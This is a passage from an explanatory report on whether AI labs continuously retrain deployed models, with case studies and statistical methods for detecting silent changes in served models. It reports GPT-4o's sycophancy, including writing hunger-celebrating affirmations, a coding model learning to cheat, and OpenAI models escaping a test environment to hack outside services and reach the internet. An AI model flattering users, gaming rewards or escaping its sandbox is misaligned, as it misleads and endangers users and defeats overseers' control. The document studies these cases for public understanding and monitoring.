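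Beta 2 is the best-documented of these upgrades. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released*, which draws on Grok's official account, lists five improvements: better instruction following, fewer false claims of the kind the announcement calls "capability hallucinations", cleaner formatting of scientific text, better-timed image searches, and more reliable handling of multiple images. New weights could account for all five, but a developer can also change when a model searches for images by rewriting its instructions, and can fix how formulas display by changing the app. Better instructions could also partly explain the first two improvements. LatestLY's article does not mention weights.

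A weekly schedule that began on 17 February would have produced four updates by 18 March. SpaceXSI's notes contain one entry for Grok 4.20, on 10 March, when developers got access. These notes cover the developer service, so xAI could have updated the consumer app every week without listing the updates there. Developers apparently got fixed copies. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* gives one version a name ending in 0309, presumably for 9 March, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists a release date of 14 April for the reasoning version.

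None of these documents shows that Grok's weights changed. A new checkpoint every week would count as rolling release, and it is entirely plausible given that Cursor's cycle is much faster. But weekly revisions to Grok's instructions and search tools would fit the published list about as well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published much more about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the facts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a way of making answers look better without improving them, by exploiting quirks in the people who judge them. Sycophancy is therefore similar to the faults that Composer learned.

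According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started rolling out a model update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

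Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy before OpenAI explained it. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* recounts that ChatGPT agreed with people even when an assistant should have objected, and that Simon Willison and the researcher Ethan Mollick gathered examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*.

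OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found the post-mortem "relatively thin".

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

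A small invented example shows how the balance can tip. A user presents a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the two answers earn

frank: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

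The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 0.375. Below that, the extra signal does no visible harm in this case, so a developer who raised the weight in small steps would get little warning.

OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for a related reason. The company tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Cursor expected unhappy users to expose a model that had learned to cheat, whereas ChatGPT's users rewarded sycophancy, at least in the short run.

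The episode was not continuous training by the definitions used here. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks, and each went through new training and a review. User ratings influenced the weights, but only through a training run that ended before the rollout, so the released model was not learning from its conversations as they happened. OpenAI still disclosed the update poorly. It expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

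Anyone watching ChatGPT that week could have seen its behaviour change three times, with the rollout, the new system prompt and the rollback. The new prompt did not alter the weights. MacStories suggested a system prompt change as a possible cause of the flattery, but OpenAI later attributed it mostly to training. The public had correctly noticed the flattery but could not determine its cause from the outside.

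### How far the traces carry over

Cursor's training loop depends on telemetry, the records that software sends back about its use. A code editor supplies unusually good records because it can check later whether an edit is still there. OpenAI's A/B tests of ChatGPT relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are better measures of whether people liked an answer than of whether it was right. A frontier laboratory with its own coding tool could collect what Cursor collects. But companies also record usage to fix crashes and plan capacity, so telemetry is weak evidence of live training. Its absence would be stronger evidence against such training, because a company can't train on reactions it doesn't record.

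Permission to train on user data is also weak evidence that a laboratory trains continuously. But a laboratory whose terms forbid such training would have to break them to train on live use as Cursor does.

Customers can notice frequent A/B tests when two accounts get persistently different behaviour under the same model name. At Cursor, one of those accounts might be using a checkpoint only hours old, while at OpenAI it might be using a candidate from a finished training run. The account's owner couldn't tell which kind of model it was. Tests of instructions or interface designs also produce similar splits, so even a new split every week would show only that the company runs many experiments.

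A model's habits are more useful as evidence if someone records when they change. GPT-4o's flattery spread during a two-day rollout and went away after the rollback. Composer's editing rate declined over time as training kept pushing in one direction. Drift in many small steps fits rolling release better than a single jump does. Observers would need to follow individual accounts to tell the two apart, because a staged rollout changes the average across users gradually even when each account changes only once. Statistical tests of the served model can make this comparison more rigorous, but observers would still have to distinguish new weights from new instructions.

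Cursor's five-hour cycle is the trait least likely to carry over to frontier laboratories. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but agents that work alone for several hours get feedback later, and Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle as tasks grow. A general-purpose model also needs broader checks than a coding assistant. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as poor reliability or personality changes, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. These steps are hard to fit into five hours. A frontier laboratory that trained on live use might therefore update its model every week or two, which would look like ordinary maintenance from outside.

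The known cases are also a skewed sample. Cursor chose to publish its method, but OpenAI explained its thumbs-up signal only after users complained about the results. If the signal had made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable and nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have had no reason to write a post-mortem.

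## What the laboratories have said and published

Cursor described its live training in engineering posts. Suspicion about the general-purpose models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has grown mainly from a forecast written as fiction and a few remarks by Anthropic staff on podcasts. The incident reports that OpenAI published in 2026 reveal more about how a frontier laboratory trains its models.

### Where the suspicion came from

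*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional laboratory called OpenBrain. By late 2025 in the story, OpenBrain keeps retraining its model Agent-1 to add data or repair weaknesses, so "finishes training" has become "a bit of a misnomer". In the January 2027 chapter, "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning", OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost without interruption, by reinforcement learning on a growing stock of video games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day it replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

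OpenBrain continuously trains Agent-2 internally on tasks the company sets, and its researchers use the model, each managing a team of AIs. The public gets periodic releases of separately named models, such as Agent-1-mini.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the passage as a forecast. They warn that their picture of the time up to the end of 2026 has a much firmer basis than what follows, which includes Agent-2. The story shows that informed people found daily retraining plausible in 2025, but it is not evidence that anyone was doing it, even though Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI.

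Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prompted speculation with a remark on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. Transformer, which misdates the remark to August, quotes him as having "some evidence" that continual learning, researchers' usual term for learning that goes on after deployment, is easier than it seems. The transcript in The Singju Post (2025) has a weaker wording, "maybe some evidence".

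Kantrowitz had asked about models' inability to learn after release. Amodei replied that models would transform the economy even without that ability. He added that they already learn within the context window, although their weights "may not change", and that the window could grow to 100 million words. He then described two kinds of learning that do update the weights: an inner loop, in which a model learns during one long episode, such as a series of jobs on the same codebase, and an outer loop, in which it learns across many episodes.

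Amodei gave no formula, but a common way to set up such training is to maximise

*J*(θ) = E[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ], with each action *a*ₜ drawn from π(*a* | *h*ₜ, θ).

Here *r*ₜ is the score at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is everything the model has seen and done in the episode so far. The weights θ stay the same throughout the episode. If the model does its twentieth job better than its first, that is because *h*₂₀ contains the record of the nineteen earlier jobs. Training favours weights that make good use of such a record, and a company can do all of this training before release. So even the part of Amodei's answer that concerns weights is compatible with periodic release.

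gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast in December 2025 that continual learning would probably get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others left out the "probably" when they repeated the prediction. One commentator called it the most consequential statement from inside a laboratory since Amodei's forecasts about human-level AI. The prediction also implies that, as far as Douglas knew, nobody had solved continual learning yet.

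### From confident remarks to "they already have it"

Concluding from these remarks that a laboratory secretly trains continuously requires accepting five claims: that the speakers had seen good experimental results, that the results concerned lasting changes to weights, that the method works on a frontier model, that the company has used it, and that the company has successfully hidden this. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Some of the claims are more likely than others.

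Amodei had probably seen unpublished results. A chief executive hears about experiments long before anyone publishes them, and Anthropic keeps some methods to itself. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude, Anthropic's model, was so good at code, Amodei said the company didn't talk about that externally. But he also had commercial reasons to sound confident. Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion by then, and Kantrowitz had just called the missing ability a "glaring liability" in the kind of product Anthropic sells.

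It is much less clear that the results concerned weights, because people use "continual learning" for very different things. Patel defines it as updating a model's weights from deployment. Amodei, talking to him in early 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, named only one concrete route to it, a longer context. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* applies the term to notes that a model writes and later reads. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that companies can get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale their systems. A researcher who shares that view could announce a satisfying solution without having changed any weights after release.

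Amodei's statements in early 2026 also count against the idea that Anthropic was already using a solution. He told Patel that the company was "working on that too" and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. In February he told the columnist Ross Douthat that deployed agents did not learn continuously and had a fixed set of weights, which made it easier to keep them aligned. He also wondered whether an international agreement might one day rule out continual learning for safety reasons. If live use was changing the weights of Anthropic's public models at the time, what he told Douthat was false, which is more serious than keeping quiet about a method.

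This is the most direct denial from the head of a frontier laboratory, and it covers live updating. It doesn't clearly cover rolling release, because each checkpoint has fixed weights until the next one replaces it, but Anthropic's promise about its model IDs covers much of it. Amodei also said nothing about models that only Anthropic's staff use.

Laboratories have a motive to train on live use. Patel points out that a laboratory can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same coding problem, but can't have them all fight the same court case or build the same business. The model would have to learn such work from scarce real-world experience, which deployment supplies. By Patel's estimate, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes into answering users and does nothing to improve the model. He concludes that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. If he is right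 about its value, a company that knew how to use the data would have a strong reason to do so. But Patel is an outsider, and his claim that laboratories don't train on this data is an informed belief about their practice.

He also doubts that a company would withhold a breakthrough. He has argued that competition pushes laboratories to release early, so customers should see a broken first version of continual learning long before a good one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* he considers it "very possible in the future" that a laboratory will build vastly more capable systems, disguise the fact and not release them directly. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

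Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Few people know the technical problem better, but Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so he can't vouch for what it has done since. He also has a commercial interest in people believing that the established laboratories are missing something.

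Other insiders sounded far less confident than Amodei and Douglas. An investor asked Ali Behrouz, lead author of Google's Nested Learning work, how far his results went towards continual learning. Behrouz answered that they might be enough, but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making a model "forget a little bit less". If Amodei's optimism is treated as inside knowledge, Behrouz's doubts deserve the same weight.

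### How the prediction for 2026 stands

Public evidence up to late November 2026 does not show that Douglas's prediction came true, if a solution means lasting weight changes in a frontier model. Google had tested its sleep method over only a handful of updates, on much smaller models.

Inc. Russia describes another approach, a system called Synapse from researchers at Georgia Tech. One language model writes news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about new events, and a second model trains on this material. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including a Brazilian victory in the 2034 football World Cup, so that the second model couldn't already know the answers. The openly available model Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of the questions correctly after training with Synapse, against 53.73% with a competing method. Llama 3.1 reached 73.67%, against 63.32%. But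 the updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search worked better for those. The team has not yet tested Synapse as a system that keeps up with real news.

Companies already sell repeated retraining as "continual learning". Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models on its clients' feedback, has 18 employees and recently raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models the details of contract analysis. Trajectory's founders compare today's models to very clever graduate students in their first job. These customers pay a very small company for retraining, which suggests that the big laboratories' models don't yet learn on the job, or don't learn what these customers need.

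Douglas may already be right on a looser reading. Assistants now keep notes between sessions, which involves no continuous training, and a user who only wants the assistant to remember last month's mistake might well call that satisfying.

### What the training pauses revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August. Anthropic, which also had incidents, paused some of its riskier training environments that summer and later resumed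 most of them.

Another pause followed in September. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), one of OpenAI's advanced models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month. An agency report in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

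A company can only pause training that is under way or about to start, so these reports establish that OpenAI was training new models while it served ChatGPT. Any laboratory that wants to release a new model every few months must do the same. The reports don't establish internal continuous training, which would require one model to train without a lasting stop.

OpenAI's wording mildly suggests that its training runs end. A "largest planned" run sounds like a project with a set size and starting date. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, says that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training", which implies that training ends. But a company that sold frozen copies from an endless run could give each copy a final round of safety training and describe it in the same words. The pauses don't settle the matter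 either, because a model that paused for two weeks in August could still train for the rest of the year.

The pauses also don't show that the weights behind ChatGPT were changing. Customers don't yet have the models "intended for deployment," and Fortune reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August. OpenAI distinguishes its research settings from the settings where customers use released models.

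The pauses give outsiders an unusual opportunity to test for continuous training. If OpenAI had been sending customers a fresh checkpoint every few days from the training it halted, the served model should have stopped changing during the pause. Someone who had sampled ChatGPT's answers every day could compare the pause with the weeks before and after it. If the answers had drifted until 20 September, held steady, and started drifting again after 1 October, that pattern would be hard to explain by periodic releases. The August pause is a poorer test because smaller training runs continued. Even in September, OpenAI stopped training only its most capable models, so a less capable model behind the service could have kept changing.

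OpenAI's changelog lists too few updates for this comparison. It lists no update to chat-latest between 20 September and 1 October, but only three in the 132 days from 28 May to 7 October. If updates came at random at that rate, about 78% of 11-day periods would have none.

The September pause also shows how a test could mislead. OpenAI announced on 25 September, during the pause, that it had fixed the image-encoding bug. A tester using images might have seen a sudden improvement even though training of the most capable models was paused.

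### Unreleased models at work inside the company

The August post is also evidence that OpenAI's staff use models before release. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on "internal deployments of frontier models", and it mentions coding agents and long-running sessions. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools, "not just RL training and evaluations". The rule would make little sense if people were only training and testing Astra. NDTV likewise reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

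This would be internal continuous training only if staff used the model that was being trained. If engineers got a further-trained version each day for months, OpenBrain's Agent-2 would have a real counterpart. OpenAI lists internal deployments and training runs as separate activities, but that doesn't show whether its staff use such a model. One would expect a separate listing if staff used frozen copies, but OpenBrain could list them separately too, because its researchers use a frozen copy of Agent-2 each day until the next day's version replaces it.

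The supply of training tasks also fits the story. InfoCom cites an OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously but whose job the company has confirmed. He wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments, which need access to many different tools and resources. This is better evidence than an unverified leak, and it describes an operation that, like OpenBrain, constantly produces new tasks. OpenAI could use those tasks in one continuous run or in a series of separate ones.

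Talk of self-improving AI has further confused the question of whether laboratories train models continuously. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that laboratories define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some count any contribution by AI to better models, while others mean a process that runs without people. Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development concerns who does the work, not whether training is continuous. A company could let AI do all the research and still produce one finished model after another, or have people run a training process that never ends. John Thickstun of Cornell University and Elon Musk both described separate generations of models. Thickstun noted that developers have for years used one generation to write code for the next, and Musk, who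 said in March that people were "less and less in the loop" at xAI, also spoke of "every successive model".

### Permission to train on conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It extended storage to five years for those who allowed it. OpenAI has a similar setting for personal accounts, and Google has one for its Gemini app.

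The permission would serve a single run the following year as well as it would serve continuous training, though a suspicious reader might connect the change to Amodei's remark a month earlier. The five-year storage period fits slow use of the data better than fast use. Cursor's loop would gain little from such an archive because it needs reactions to the current checkpoint. The archive would be more useful to a company that occasionally assembles a large body of data for a new model. This is only a weak sign of periodic release, because Anthropic could also train on fresh chats within hours and store them afterwards.

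Statements that a model doesn't learn from a chat need equally careful reading. Transformer writes that telling a model it did a good job "won't affect its weights at all". That is ordinarily true of the conversation itself, but in the GPT-4o episode of 2025, users' thumbs-up ratings did influence the weights through a later training run. A company that practised rolling release could truthfully say that its model does not learn during a conversation, and users might take this to mean that their conversations never change the model.

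### Job adverts and unnamed staff

A job advert for a continual-learning researcher would show that a laboratory is working on the problem, as Amodei has already said Anthropic is. An advert for engineers to keep a training system running day and night would prove little more, because an ordinary run that lasts for months needs them too. An advert could be strong evidence only if it described the process, such as deploying a new checkpoint of a public assistant every day. Even then, it might describe a plan that the company later dropped.

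Press reports based on conversations with researchers mostly cover the researchers' interests and worries. In The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo writes that the field has many ideas for models that learn continually. Some researchers also want to change the usual order of training, in which a model first acquires broad knowledge and then specialises. David Luan of Amazon asked why a company should teach poetry to a model that will only handle customer refunds. These remarks describe how researchers would like to train models and don't show what any company is doing now.

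TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, a Turkish account of a November 2026 Axios report, says that unnamed sources credited Anthropic and OpenAI with systems far more advanced than their public models. It also says that the companies were struggling to control these systems even in internal tests, and that people at the companies and in the wider research community had discussed keeping the most advanced future models in-house or ceasing to train new ones. If the sources are right, outsiders can't judge the laboratories' best models by the ones they can buy. But the report does not mention continuous training, and an unreleased model can also be frozen.

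OpenAI has thousands of researchers working on its training environments, so it would find it hard to keep an endless training run secret for years. The lack of a leak is therefore evidence against such a run, but only weak evidence, because an engineer who has watched the same model train for eleven months, with a copy occasionally released to customers, may not think there is anything to leak.

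## Statistical tests of whether a served model has changed

To test a served model, an outsider sends it the same prompts at two different times and compares the answers. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of answers is the same both times:

*P*₁(*y* | *x*) = *P*₂(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x*.

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ give the probability of an answer *y* at the earlier and the later time. The tester calculates how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the data. If it would do so very rarely, the tester rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the served system has changed. Failing to reject the hypothesis is weaker evidence that the system is unchanged, because the tester has tried only a few prompts a limited number of times and may have missed a small change.

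### Why a frozen model gives varying answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The model calculates a score *z* for every possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, which sets how much the draw favours high scores. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely as the other at *T* = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0 the software takes the token with the highest score.

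Some variation remains even then. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which a processor adds long lists of numbers, and because it rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests can also go to different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025. The log probabilities of the next tokens varied from one request to the next, but their averages stayed steady.

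OpenAI's older developer API returns a code with each answer, the system fingerprint, which should identify the configuration that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using the same prompt and account throughout. GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot returned 129 different codes, and the most common appeared on only 10.2% of answers. Even the most stable of the six model names, the May 2024 snapshot, returned 37. Anyone who treated each new code as a sign of training would report training almost daily. But OpenAI is unlikely to have been rotating 129 sets of weights for one old snapshot. The codes more probably reflect differences in hardware and serving software, though OpenAI has never documented exactly what they cover and now marks them as deprecated.

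### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at recognising prime numbers and writing code, and many users took this as proof of a decline they already suspected. The article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, without either checking. The June version's usual answer was therefore right for numbers that were not prime. The study also judged code only by whether it ran unedited, so the June version lost points for adding explanatory text. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was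 very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

The objection matters less here because someone looking for hidden training doesn't need to know whether a model got better or worse. But OpenAI openly sold the two versions under different dates, so the comparison could not reveal a silent update. Benchmarks are also an expensive way to look for silent updates. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

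### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and his co-authors found a much cheaper method for providers that return log probabilities. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, of which a provider returns between 5 and 20. After repeating this *N* times in each of two periods, the tester averages the values for each token. If a token is missing from one of the lists, it gets the lowest value in that list, since its real value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

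*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ | *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ |,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and the later period, and *n* is the number of tokens.

The tester then has to decide whether *S* is larger than chance would produce. If nothing has changed, the answers from the two periods are interchangeable. A permutation test therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the observed one.

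An invented example has two tokens and three answers a day. The first token has log probabilities of −1.02, −1.00 and −0.98 on Monday, and −1.12, −1.10 and −1.08 on Tuesday. The second has −2.01, −2.00 and −1.99 on Monday, and −1.96, −1.95 and −1.94 on Tuesday. The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.05, so *S* = 0.075. Six answers can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the real division and the same division with the days swapped give an *S* as large as 0.075. The *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is not convincing. With ten answers a day, or 20 requests in total, there are 184,756 divisions, and an equally clean separation would have a *p*-value of about 0.00001, even if the shift was far too small to notice in the text of the answers.

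To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some on up to 512 real conversations, one conversation per step, and damaged others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They also mixed their test prompts with simulated traffic, so the batches varied as they would in a real service.

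The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger *S* than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test that used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing, which compares longer answers, scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs $332 a year with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Log probability tracking with the letter "x" costs $0.14, because each of the year's 8,760 requests uses only two or three tokens.

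The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, even though the letter "x" was unrelated to it. Changes made with LoRA were much harder to detect. In the smallest model, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and about as far as 256 LoRA steps. A provider that keeps a LoRA adapter for each customer and updates it slightly every day would therefore be the hardest to catch, although the small changes could add up over months.

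### What the field study found

Because the cost was low, Chauvin and his co-authors could monitor 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months of 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
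| Seven others | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

The change at xAI affected Grok 4. At least one of the two changes on Azure affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers detected none on OpenAI's own endpoints. The other 34 changes all affected open-weight models, and most came from companies that host such models for others. These hosts have little reason to train the models continuously but strong reasons to adjust their machines. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers.

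Finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years limits how often OpenAI's endpoints can have changed. If detectable changes occur at random at an average rate of λ per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none is exp(−6.9λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

exp(−6.9λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / 6.9 ≈ 3/6.9 ≈ 0.43.

If detectable changes had occurred at a rate above 0.43 per endpoint per year, or about one every 28 months, the chance of detecting at least one would have exceeded 95%.

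The calculation assumes that all 19 endpoints change independently and at the same rate. But OpenAI's endpoints overlap. Ristea and Mavroudis found in 2026 that the general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprint codes with the August 2024 snapshot, as one would expect if both names led to the same model. In the extreme case, every change hits all 19 endpoints at once, so the study amounts to one observation lasting about 4.4 months, and the upper bound rises to about 8 changes a year. That would still rule out detectable changes made every week, or every five hours as at Cursor.

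The bound also applies only to the models in the sample, which include the GPT-4.1 series and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. A company that practised rolling release would do so in its consumer app or behind an alias such as chat-latest, not behind a dated snapshot. The result is reassuring about OpenAI's fixed versions in 2025, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models of 2026.

### Why slow drift passes unnoticed

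The bound depends above all on what counts as "detectable", and the field study used a far stricter rule than the controlled experiments. For each endpoint, the researchers compared two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, or one day with the next. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically risen or fallen by a factor of 2.7. A single fine-tuning step, which the method detected in the controlled experiments, could easily produce an *S* below 1.0.

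Suppose a laboratory replaces its served model every night, and each new checkpoint moves every token's average log probability by 0.02. Without random noise, a comparison of one day with the next always gives *S* = 0.02, a fiftieth of the threshold, however long the training goes on. A comparison with a fixed reference from the first day measures the accumulated shift. This grows in proportion to the number of days if all the shifts go the same way, but typically only with the square root of that number if each goes up or down at random.

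| | Shifts all one way | Shifts in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| *S* against the previous day | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *S* against day 0, after 25 days | 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| *S* against day 0, after 100 days | 2.0 | about 0.2 |
| Time until *S* against day 0 passes 1.0 | 51 days | about 7 years |

The test therefore needs a lower threshold as well as a fixed reference. With a threshold of 0.1, it would typically detect the random drift after about 25 days. The random drift probably resembles real training more closely than the steady drift does, at least for this prompt, because no developer's scoring rule depends on how a model answers the letter "x". Training can move other behaviour steadily, as when Cursor's training pushed Composer towards asking more questions. Prompts about situations the training covers, such as a risky edit in a piece of code, might show a steadier movement.

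The second half of the rule could also miss changes in a model that is updated constantly. If a model changed a great deal every day, *S* and its recent average would both stay high. With an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a new value would have to reach 3.9 before the rule reported anything. The rule suits a service that usually stays the same and occasionally changes sharply, but under rolling release, earlier changes would raise the average used to test each new one.

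Such strictness was justified because an ordinary test, repeated without end, eventually raises a false alarm even on a stable model, as Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would give about 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in a related setting, the monitoring of AI models that grade other models' answers. A common test with no correction for repetition raised false alarms on 75% of the stable data streams in one collection and 67% in another. A classical detector with a properly calibrated threshold avoided these false alarms but missed a real but subtle change.

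Evidence can also accumulate from one comparison to the next. Stability Monitor, a system that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, works in this way. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with a fixed baseline. It then turns the *p*-values into e-values, which are multipliers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. One simple conversion is

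*e* = 1/(2√*p*),

which gives 5 for a *p*-value of 0.01, 1 for 0.25 and 0.5 for 1. The tester multiplies the results as they come in. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 for an unchanged model is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Seven comparisons with a *p*-value of 0.1 each give a product of about 25. None of the seven would be convincing alone.

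In Leshin and colleagues' trials, the system detected a new model, a new version or new serving software at the next check. A small but lasting change, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. Because the baseline is fixed, the comparisons are not independent, and an unrepresentative first sample makes every later one look slightly different. Stability Monitor adopts a new baseline after each detection, so a tester studying rolling release should also keep the original baseline and every raw answer.

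### Prompts on the border between two answers

Log probability tracking works only where the provider cooperates. In 2025, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. That September, OpenAI also began rejecting requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although its own interface still accepted them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, which needs only the output tokens.

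B3IT looks for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If their scores differ by a gap *g*, the leading token has the probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)),

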